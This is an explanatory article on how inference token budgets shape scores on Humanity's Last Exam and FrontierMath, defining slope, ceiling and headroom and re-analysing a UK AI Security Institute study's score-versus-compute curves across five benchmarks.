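# Reading benchmarks that still improve at high inference budgets: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and the estimation of headroom

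## What Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath test, and how compute enters the score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers on which researchers score large language models. HLE covers expert knowledge in more than a hundred academic subjects, and FrontierMath covers advanced mathematics. Their makers built them because older tests had become too easy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that models had already passed 90% on a popular test of general knowledge, which left little room to measure further improvement.

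A model's score on both benchmarks depends a good deal on inference compute, the computation it may use while answering. Evaluators usually count this in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that HLE and FrontierMath are among the benchmarks where scores keep rising well beyond the usual token budget. A score such as "40% on HLE" is therefore incomplete without the budget the model was given.

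### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released HLE in January 2025. The accompanying paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reached its tenth version in February 2026. The finished exam has 2,500 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. About 24% are multiple choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer. Because 14% of the questions require reading a diagram or figure, Scale AI keeps a separate leaderboard for the roughly 2,150 text-only questions.

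Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers first tested every submission on several leading models. An exact-answer question went on to human review only if those models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed. Two rounds of expert review cut these to 2,700. The organisers then removed faulty questions and questions that a web search could answer, replaced some of them from a reserve pool, and settled on 2,500. Models scored very low on HLE at launch partly because this process had removed questions that leading models could already answer.

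Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reprints one public question: "In Greek mythology, who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather?" The answer is a single name, though it is somewhat open to dispute because ancient authors disagree about who Jason's mother was. Another public question concerns the forces on a block that slides along a frictionless rail while attached to a rigid rod. A second language model grades each response by deciding whether it matches the reference answer. Scale AI uses OpenAI's o3-mini for this.

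### FrontierMath

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson introduced the mathematics benchmark *FrontierMath* in November 2024 for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed new, unpublished problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Every answer must be something a computer can check, such as a large integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and reviewers look for problems where a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A script, not a language model, grades each answer by comparing it with the known solution.

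One public FrontierMath sample concerns a sequence of integers in which a fixed rule determines each term from earlier ones. The solver has to find a prime p for which the sequence is continuous in the p-adic sense, where two integers count as close if a high power of p divides their difference. The solver can work out on paper the condition p must meet, then write a program to search for it. Combining theory and computation in this way helps on many FrontierMath problems.

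FrontierMath's Tier 1 problems are roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 graduate level and Tier 3 research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* put their shares of the problems at 20%, 40% and 40% in early 2025. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a small set of exceptionally hard problems. After a large correction in June 2026, the benchmark holds 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only twelve are public, and Epoch AI bases its headline scores on the private ones.

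FrontierMath is only partly private, because OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, before the June correction the company could see all 290 problems then in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems and 42% of the held-out ones in Tiers 1–3, but 25% and 55% in Tier 4. The differences point in opposite directions and neither is statistically significant, so this comparison gives no real evidence that access helped.

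To measure human performance, Epoch AI had eight teams, about forty strong mathematicians in all, work on 23 FrontierMath problems for four and a half hours. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI cautions that people might do substantially better with more time. Likewise, a model that has to stop at a token limit might do substantially better with a higher limit.

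### Tokens, budgets and the program around the model

An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the tokens in it, called reasoning tokens, count as output even when the user never sees them. In the simplest kind of test, the usual one for HLE, the evaluator sends the question once, and the model reasons and writes one answer.

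FrontierMath needs a more complex setup. The model gets tools, which are programs it can invoke by writing a request in a set format. Epoch AI's test has two, one that runs Python code and one that submits the answer. A scaffold is an ordinary program that sends the problem to the model, runs any code the model requests, adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. It repeats this until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. One attempt, from the prompt to the stop, is a trajectory. The token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one trajectory, and the protocol is the full set of test rules (budget, tools, number of submissions, feedback, stopping rule and scoring).

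Epoch AI's budget is 1,000,000 tokens, counting both input and output. In practice the model has less, because once it reaches 660,000 tokens the scaffold forces it to submit in its next message. A run that ends without a submission scores zero, however close the model was to the answer.

A usual allowance for an HLE run is 64,000 tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues tried 5 million. The larger allowance is 78 times the smaller, but a rough calculation shows that the model does not think for 78 times as long.

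In a single call with a 64,000-token budget, the model can use nearly all the tokens for writing, which allows about 48,000 words of reasoning followed by one answer. A 5-million-token run consists of many calls, and the model rereads the transcript at each one. If each call adds 4,000 tokens, everything stays in the transcript, and rereading counts toward the budget, the tenth call uses 40,000 tokens, of which 36,000 are rereading. If the scaffold also replaces the transcript with a short summary once it passes 130,000 tokens, the threshold that McFadyen and colleagues used, 5 million tokens cover about 81 calls, ignoring the length of the summaries. The model writes about 324,000 tokens in those calls.

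So with 78 times the budget, the model writes about five times as much, and more than nine tenths of the tokens are spent on rereading. The exact split depends on the length of the calls and how much old reasoning the scaffold keeps. The larger budget mostly gives the model the chance to check an answer, drop it, try another approach and, where the protocol permits, submit again.

A limit on output tokens and a limit on total tokens (input, output and reasoning) are nearly the same for a single call but very different for a long run. Published budgets do not always specify which limit applies.

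### Slope, plateau, ceiling, and two things called headroom

Write S(T) for the score that a model reaches with a budget of T tokens under a given protocol. Gains tend to come with multiples of compute, so the natural measure of steepness is the slope, in percentage points per tenfold increase:

slope between T₁ and T₂ = [S(T₂) − S(T₁)] / log₁₀(T₂ / T₁)

If a model scores 40% with 64,000 tokens and 51% with 5 million (invented figures), the budget has grown by 1.89 factors of ten, so the slope is 11 / 1.89, or about 5.8 points per tenfold increase. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where the slope is close to zero under the protocol in use. The ceiling is the score the model would approach under that protocol with unlimited compute. Nobody can observe a ceiling directly, so it has to be inferred by extrapolation or argument.

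People use "headroom" for two different quantities. A model's headroom is its ceiling minus the score measured so far. McFadyen and colleagues use the word roughly in this way when they report substantial headroom on HLE and FrontierMath beyond the usual budgets. A benchmark's headroom, better called "room left on the benchmark", is the highest score that the answer key allows (below 100% if the key contains mistakes) minus the best score of any model. When someone calls a benchmark saturated, they usually mean that this room has run out.

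Either one can be large while the other is small, as two invented benchmarks show. The tested model is an older one on benchmark A and the record holder on benchmark B.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score the key allows | 96% | 96% |
| Best score by any model | 94% | 30% |
| Score of the tested model now | 40% | 30% |
| Ceiling of the tested model | 62% | 31% |
| Headroom of the tested model | 22 points | 1 point |
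| Room left on the benchmark | 2 points | 66 points |

On benchmark A, the older model would gain a lot from a bigger budget, although the benchmark has little room left. On benchmark B, more tokens would not improve the best current model's score, so progress has to come from a better model or a better protocol. A record holder's headroom can never exceed the room left on the benchmark, because its ceiling cannot be higher than the answer key allows, so only a model that trails the leader can have more headroom than that.

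### Scores at launch and since

When HLE came out, the best model was OpenAI's o1 with 8.3%, Live Science reports. Its makers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.4%, followed by its Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%, on *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. Scale AI reports a margin of about two points either way for its top scores. If the margin here is similar, the order of those two models is uncertain.

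These figures are not directly comparable, because the boards differ in which models they include and how they run them. In March 2026, weeks after the 48.4% record, the top score on Scale AI's text-only board was 37.7%. Compute settings also vary within a single board. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 separately at its "max" and "xhigh" settings, which control how much effort the model puts into an answer.

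FrontierMath scores rose further. In November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. Tier 4 scores started at about 5% in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, still on the uncorrected problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Better models account for much of this rise, but over the same period Epoch AI's standard budget also grew from 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, and the answer key improved.

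In the terms defined above, Tier 4 has almost no room left. GPT-5.4 Pro may still have plenty of headroom on it, but we can't tell from its 38%, because one score at one budget doesn't show how the score changes with budget. HLE still has a lot of room. The best score, Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4%, is 38.6 points short of 100% and nearly 30 points short of the roughly 90% that Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields. We can't tell from that score how many of those points the model could gain with a larger budget.

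Newer models have come out since, so 61.4% may no longer be the record. Attention has also shifted to other tests. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed HLE as a legacy evaluation and included a test called HLE-Diamond in its current index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi's list of the benchmarks in its launch graphs, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, includes neither HLE nor FrontierMath. Epoch AI has turned to problems without a known answer. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which an AI system has to prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

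## Drawing a curve of score against compute

To measure a slope, an evaluator needs a model's score at many budgets. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposed curves of performance against compute instead. To draw one, the evaluator has to choose a horizontal axis, which source of extra compute to vary, and what counts as a success. Each choice can make the same model's curve look steeper or flatter on the same questions.

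### Tokens, money or time

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the options in a July 2026 note on capability metrics. It writes s(x) for the score an agent reaches after using an amount x of money, tokens or time.

Tokens are the easiest unit of compute to count. The scaffold adds them up during the run, and the total doesn't depend on prices or on how busy the servers are. But the computation per token varies, since a larger model does more arithmetic for each one. A count of total tokens also gives reread tokens the same weight as newly written ones, although providers usually charge much less for rereading. So token counts work well for comparing one model's scores at different budgets, but less well for comparing two models.

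Measuring cost in dollars puts different models and people on one scale, which is why METR wants dollars for comparisons between agents and humans. But prices and cost estimates change. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, plotted the scores of OpenAI's o3 model against cost per task. Ord (2025) pointed out that they later raised their estimate for o3's cheaper setting from $20 to $200 per task. A revision like that moves a point to the right by a factor of ten without changing its score.

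*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a rough guide to what large token budgets cost. With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Single runs at very large budgets are therefore affordable, but running many tasks with several repeats is expensive.

Users notice how long a run takes, but that depends on server speed as well as on the model. Some benchmarks still set their limits in time. TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line, allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task. To convert these limits to tokens, McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens each of their own runs had used by the time it would have reached the limit. They averaged these counts within each model and took the median across models,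 which gave limits of roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens.

They did the same for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks whose evaluators limit the number of turns (calls to the model). Limits of 50 to 250 turns correspond to 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Tokens grow 34-fold when turns grow 5-fold because the model rereads the transcript on every turn.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

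Budgets span several factors of ten, so nearly everyone plots them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If the curve is straight on such an axis, then

S(T) = a + b · log₁₀(T)

where b is the slope in points per tenfold increase. To gain one more point, the budget has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/b), and this factor is the same everywhere on the line.

The invented model from the previous section rose from 40% with 64,000 tokens to 51% with 5 million, a slope of 5.8 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Each further point therefore multiplies the budget by 10^(1/5.8), or about 1.49. Going from 40% to 41% takes an extra 31,000 tokens, and going from 45% to 46% takes about 226,000. The last step, from 50% to 51%, takes about 1.6 million, over fifty times as many as the first, though the two steps look identical on the chart.

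The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), written after OpenAI presented its o1 model with charts of this type. Readers are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as on charts of Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential growth in the thing people want. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means exponential growth in cost. In a later essay, Ord found such a line for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget also added about the same number of points.

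A straight line is also weak evidence that a model uses its compute well. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The Forethought essay points out that these brute-force curves also look quite straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force but thought OpenAI's chart gave little evidence either way.

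Such a line cannot go on forever, because a score cannot pass 100%. Over a wide enough range of compute, the curve is an S, nearly flat at the bottom, steepest in the middle and flat again at the top. Two models with the same underlying ability to use compute can therefore have different slopes if one scores 50% and the other 90%.

METR distinguishes log-linear returns, where each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points, from log-log returns, where each tenfold increase multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. A rise from 40% to 50% with ten times the compute fits both, but after two more tenfold increases the score would be 70% under log-linear returns and about 78% under log-log returns. METR adds that some data may fit neither.

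Ord also used the logarithmic axis to distinguish three kinds of improvement. A newer model's curve may lie further to the left, meaning it reaches the same scores with a constant fraction of the compute, or it may level off higher or be steeper. He thinks the last two are worth more than the first. His example of a steeper curve is alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. It halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead and so doubles the slope. To see any of these improvements, an evaluator needs curves that overlap on the horizontal axis. The ARC-AGI chart had no point where o1 and o3 used the same amount of compute.

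### Which source of compute to vary

The simplest way to get several points is to vary the model's reasoning-effort setting, using levels such as "xhigh" and "max" on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The evaluator runs the whole benchmark once per setting and plots each score against the average number of tokens used. But the developer decides what each setting does, and "high" for one model may mean several times as many tokens as "high" for another. The curve also has only as many points as there are settings, usually a few, and it ends at the highest setting.

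A token budget gives finer control. The evaluator can run the benchmark separately at, say, 1, 2, 5 and 10 million tokens, or run it once at 10 million, record when each correct answer arrives, and use the same run to work out the scores at smaller budgets. The second method uses at most 10 million tokens per attempt, compared with up to 18 million for the first. It also removes some noise, because all points on the curve come from the same attempts.

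METR warns that reading scores at small budgets off a long run matches running separately at each budget only if the agent's behavior depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to come. A person works differently with a day for a problem than with a week, and a model that knows its budget may do the same. Epoch AI's scaffold also forces the model to submit an answer near the end of its budget, whereas a 10-million-token run read at the 1-million mark gets no credit for an answer the model was close to submitting. Reading small budgets off long runs can therefore make scores at small budgets too low and the curve too steep. METR says that nobody knows how large the effect of expectations is in practice.

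Both methods normally set the same maximum budget for every question. As METR notes, allocating the same average budget mostly to questions where more work helps would produce a different curve.

Evaluators can also allow repeated submissions, so that a model can revise its answer. The horizontal axis can then count submissions as well as tokens. Alternatively, evaluators can start several independent runs of the same question. AISI's June study measured this with pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k runs solves, and split a fixed total budget evenly among the k runs to make the comparison fair. A model that solves a question in 20% of its runs will solve it at least once in five independent runs with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The model itself is no better, and a user who can't recognise the right answer among the five gains much less than the curve suggests. *More compute,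 more capability*, AISI's summary of the study for general readers, calls one long run serial spending and several shorter ones parallel spending.

### What counts as a success

McFadyen and colleagues credit a trajectory with its best submission, from the moment that submission arrives. Let sᵢ be the best score among all the submissions in trajectory i. For HLE and FrontierMath this is 1 if any submission is correct and 0 if none is. Let κᵢ be the number of total tokens the trajectory had used when it first reached that score. Then

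Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average over all N trajectories:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ(t)

In an invented example, one model makes five runs on HLE questions, with a cap of 5 million tokens and no feedback on whether its answers are correct.

| Run | What happens | sᵢ | κᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Submits the right answer at 40,000 tokens and sticks to it | 1 | 40,000 |
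| B | Wrong at 60,000, right at 300,000, then switches to a wrong answer at 900,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| C | Wrong at 500,000 and at 1.2 million, right at 2 million | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| D | Submits the same wrong answer three times and stops at 150,000 | 0 | none |
| E | Submits several wrong answers and reaches the cap | 0 | none |

At 64,000 tokens only run A has produced a correct answer, so S is 1/5, or 20%. At 300,000 run B joins it, and at 2 million run C does. An evaluator could also score the same runs by the latest submission so far, or by the first submission only:

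| Tokens | Any correct submission so far | Latest submission | First submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 900,000 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 2,000,000 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 5,000,000 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, the slope is about 21 points per tenfold increase under the first rule, 11 under the second and zero under the third. Scores in the left-hand column can never fall, because run B keeps its credit after its answer is no longer correct. A cumulative curve therefore cannot show a model losing correct answers, even when this happens often.

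The generous rule measures whether the model could find the solution at all. For most uses the last answer matters more, since people usually take the final reply. McFadyen and colleagues rescored their no-feedback runs by first and by last submission, and the scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

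On SWE-Bench Pro they report no drop, because models settled on correct solutions and kept them. This explains why scoring the last submission caused no drop, but not why scoring the first caused none, since they found that resubmitting without feedback raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 12.7 points. Their findings about serial and parallel spending held under all three rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked one submission from each run recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

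The formula counts runs D and E both as failures at 5 million tokens, but D stopped after 150,000 and E was still running when the budget ran out. E is right-censored, because a longer run might have succeeded. The horizontal axis measures the tokens a run was allowed to use, and many runs, like D, use far fewer.

On a test with partial credit, the formula makes the left end of the curve too low and exaggerates any later gain. For example, a HealthBench run that scores 0.45 on its first submission and 0.50 on its second counts as zero until the second submission. This hardly matters for HealthBench, where the curve was almost flat beyond the usual budget.

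The formula also helps explain why so many curves are nearly straight. When answers are scored right or wrong, S(t) is the share of runs whose first correct answer came by token t, so it rises smoothly if the number of tokens needed for success is spread evenly across several factors of ten. AISI found such a spread in cyber and software tasks, where the tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. Each larger budget is then enough for another batch of longer tasks. AISI has not tested this on HLE or FrontierMath.

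### How the UK AI Security Institute drew its curves

The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues is the most controlled attempt so far to draw these curves for several benchmarks at once. It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on the same five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Three were from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The study also added two sets of hacking tests from earlier AISI work, bringing the total to as many as twelve models.

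| Benchmark | Tasks used | Cap in total tokens | How a submission scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 100 exact-answer questions | 5 million | A language model compares it with the reference answer |
| FrontierMath | The 12 public problems | 10 million | Code written for the problem checks it |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 of 89 tasks | 10 million | Automatic tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 of 731 problems | 30 million | Automatic tests |
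| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 10 million | A language model applies a checklist by physicians |
| Cyber CTFs (reused) | 71 hacking puzzles | 50 million | The agent finds a hidden string |
| The Last Ones (reused) | One simulated attack on a company network | Up to 100 million | Milestones reached, out of nine |

On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. If every run finished, that makes 23,880 trajectories, including 6,000 on HLE and 720 on FrontierMath. The cyber data do not fit the comparison of feedback rules because they cover only one feedback condition and, for the hacking puzzles, include only the final submission.

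Runs can reach these caps because the scaffold summarises overlong transcripts (context compaction). It also lets the model submit up to 999 times. After each submission that doesn't end the run, the scaffold uses a standard message to prompt the model to consider whether its approach is likely to be correct, then refine the answer or try something substantially different.

Without feedback, the model gets the same neutral acknowledgement whether its answer is right or wrong, and the run continues even after a correct answer. With oracle feedback, the model is told when an answer is wrong, and the run ends when one is right. On HealthBench, the feedback is the number of points earned, and only full marks end a run early. Oracle feedback is realistic where something outside the model can check the work, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. It is much less realistic for expert questions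 like those in HLE, because anyone who already had the answer key would not need to ask. On the four benchmarks where an answer is simply right or wrong, scoring by the last submission and scoring by any submission give the same result with oracle feedback, because the run stops at the first correct answer. The two can differ in runs without feedback. They can also differ on HealthBench with feedback, because no run earned full marks and so a run could continue after its best submission.

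A run without feedback could keep resubmitting the same answer until its tokens ran out, so the study uses a repetition guard. When a model makes three or more submissions in a row without running code in between, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether they all mean the same thing, and if they do, the run ends. On FrontierMath, the guard checks all the submissions in the run, including those separated by code. The guard saves a lot of money, but it also affects the curves. On HLE and FrontierMath, it ended more than nine in ten of the runs without feedback, and few ended because they exhausted the budget, so the far right of those curves covers token counts that most runs never reached.

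The 100 HLE questions include no multiple-choice items because a model may submit many answers and any correct one counts, so it could try all five options and be certain of success. Guessing is harder when the answer must be exact, but still possible. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent guesses have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. The models had no tools on HLE, so their extra tokens went into more reasoning and more answers. On FrontierMath they could run code, and they submitted a short Python function that had 30 seconds to produce the answer.

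All five benchmarks use the same scaffold, so if scores rise on HLE but stay flat on HealthBench, differences in the scaffold cannot be the reason, although it may suit one test better than the other. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra compute can do, since they left out more elaborate methods such as a search that branches when it gets stuck.

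The FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points. Each model made 60 attempts per condition, five per problem, but five attempts at a problem that a model always solves provide little more information than one. If the 12 problems were a random draw from a larger pool and a model scored around 50%, the standard error could be as large as 14 points. The same calculation gives at most 5 points for HLE's 100 questions.

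The 12 problems are not a random sample, however. They are public, so newer models may have been trained on them, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge. The study also allows ten times as many tokens as Epoch AI's standard test, and many submissions instead of one.

At the 10-million cap, the six models averaged 62.5% on FrontierMath. That is well above the 50% that GPT-5.4 Pro reached on Tiers 1–3 in spring 2026, when it was near the top of the field, even though the six include a model ten months older. The study's HLE scores are also hard to compare with published ones. They come from 100 questions that aren't multiple choice, and a question counts as solved if any submission is correct. The study also uses GPT-4o-mini as the grader, while Scale AI's board uses o3-mini. The study therefore supports only comparisons among its own scores, as the budget, the model or the feedback changes.

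## Comparing gains across benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the average score on each of their five main benchmarks rose between the usual published budget and the study's own cap. Scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and HLE, and by at most slightly more than a point on each of the other three.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain in points | Runs that first succeeded in between |
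|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 84 of 720 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 712 of 6,000 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 65 of 5,160 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 16 of 6,000 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | not applicable |

The last column shows the published percentages multiplied by the number of runs. HealthBench has no count because it gives partial credit. Published evaluations of TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro use a range of limits, and the table starts from the top of each range.

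### How much the models differ

The study doesn't define its ± figures, but they can be identified as standard deviations from the gains it reports separately for runs with and without oracle feedback. On HLE these gains are 15.5 ± 12.3 with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without. If each ± is a standard deviation across the six models, then the twelve gains, one for each model under each feedback condition, have a combined standard deviation of 10.4, which matches the ± published for the overall HLE gain. The same calculation reproduces the ± for the other four benchmarks to within rounding, and it fails if the figures are standard errors.

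The ± figures describe how much the gains varied between models, and on FrontierMath they varied widely. Without feedback, the average gain was 11.4 points and the standard deviation was 12.8. A cumulative curve can't fall, so no model lost points. A spread that wide therefore means that some models gained very little while others gained 20 points or more. For example, if three models had gained nothing and three had gained 23 points each, the average would be 11.5 and the standard deviation 12.6.

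Some of the FrontierMath spread may follow release date. McFadyen and colleagues calculated each model's slope from where its score first passed 5% to where the curve flattened. On FrontierMath the rank correlation between slope and release date was 0.60, so the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 pairs. On HLE it was 0.07, or 8 of 15 pairs, which is about what chance would give. But with only six models, a random order would produce a trend as strong as FrontierMath's, in either direction, about one time in seven.

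The averages are also uncertain. Treating the six models as a random sample and dividing the standard deviations by the square root of six gives a standard error of about 4 points for both HLE and FrontierMath. The FrontierMath average is uncertain for a further reason, which is that all 84 late successes come from the same 12 problems. The closeness of the two gains, 11.7 and 11.9, is therefore a coincidence, and with a different set of models they could easily have differed by several points.

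### Points per tenfold increase

Across the gains in the table, HLE's compute budget grew 78-fold and TerminalBench's only 1.4-fold, so TerminalBench had much less opportunity to show a gain. To make the benchmarks comparable, each gain can be divided by the base-10 logarithm of its budget increase, which gives a slope in gain per tenfold increase in compute. McFadyen and colleagues do not report these slopes, so the ones below are calculated from their published averages.

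| Benchmark | Budget multiplied by | Tenfold steps | Points per tenfold increase | With oracle feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 | 1.00 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench | 1.4 | 0.14 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| HLE | 78 | 1.89 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.9 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 625 | 2.80 | 0.1 | 0.2 | below 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rise more per tenfold increase in tokens than HLE scores do, although the study describes TerminalBench as having little headroom beyond the usual budgets. Both descriptions are reasonable because TerminalBench's usual budget is far larger, at 7.3 million tokens compared with 64,000 for HLE. TerminalBench gains 9.2 points per tenfold increase, so one more point takes 28% more tokens, or about 2 million. One more point on HLE takes 44% more, but that is only about 28,000 tokens. The next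 point on TerminalBench therefore takes roughly seventy times as many tokens.

The order of the top three slopes is not reliable. TerminalBench's window is only 0.14 orders of magnitude wide, so calculating the slope multiplies any error in the gain by about seven, and the estimate uses only 65 runs. The slope's standard deviation across models and feedback conditions is 7 points per tenfold increase, compared with 5.5 for HLE and 11 for FrontierMath. TerminalBench and HLE have nearly the same slope with oracle feedback, and TerminalBench is clearly steeper only without feedback. The data do support a gap between these three benchmarks and the other two.

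The 100% maximum score can't explain that gap for SWE-Bench Pro, because its average score at the cap was about 67%, close to TerminalBench's 66% and FrontierMath's 62.5%. Even so, McFadyen and colleagues treat weak scaling as a property of their protocol, which a different scaffold might change.

The division also assumes that each curve is straight across its window, and HLE's window covers almost two tenfold steps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It tested four agent systems on four other benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. A natural baseline is 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten independent attempts will beat one further attempt ten times out of eleven. Several agents beat that rate at small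 budgets. At the largest budgets all of them, averaged over the benchmarks, fell below it, though their solutions kept improving.

If HLE's curve bends in the same way, 6.3 points per tenfold increase understates the gain early in the window and overstates it late. Comparing it with TerminalBench's 9.2 would then mean comparing an average over one long curve with the slope at one end of a different curve.

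### What counts as the usual budget

Some of the starting points in the table are uncertain. The study's table gives the usual HLE budget as 64,000 total tokens, but elsewhere the study calls it 64,000 output tokens, and its appendix gives a range of 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens. HealthBench's 16,000 is similarly unclear. FrontierMath's 1 million is clearly a total.

The difference matters because the study's scaffold allows only 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Writing 64,000 tokens would take about four full-length calls, and if the transcript kept all the reasoning, rereading it on each later call would bring the total to about 160,000 tokens.

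A run that has used 64,000 total tokens has done less work than a single call that writes 64,000 tokens, so some of HLE's 11.9 points may fall inside the usual budget. This weakens the claim about how much the usual budget misses, but the slope of 6.3 is still valid because the study's curves count total tokens throughout.

The "usual" budget also changes over time. A FrontierMath gain measured from Epoch AI's earlier, smaller budget would be at least 11.7 points. Many evaluators don't publish a budget. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources, including benchmark papers, system cards and leaderboards, and found no token limit in 42 of them.

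### Why the institute's blog post gives other figures

AISI's July 2026 summary for general readers gives much larger gains for software than the table above, which shows 1.3 and 0.3 points for the two software benchmarks. According to the summary, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro) and by about 22% on maths and academic tasks, though the budget for HLE went only to 5 million.

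Most of the discrepancy comes from the token budget at which each source starts measuring gains. The blog post starts every benchmark at 1 million tokens, which is near the bottom of the usual budget range for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The table starts at the top of that range, so it leaves out any gains made within it. The blog post also says that TerminalBench scores keep rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. With a cap of 10 million tokens, that is true only if the typical budget is about 1 million.

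The percentages are almost certainly relative increases, not percentage points, although the post doesn't specify. Neither benchmark's average gained close to 22 points. HLE's gain between 1 million and 5 million tokens can't be larger than its gain between 64,000 and 5 million, which was 11.9 points, or 15.5 with oracle feedback. FrontierMath's average rose 11.7 points, from 50.8% to 62.5%, but that is a relative increase of 23%, which fits the post's figures.

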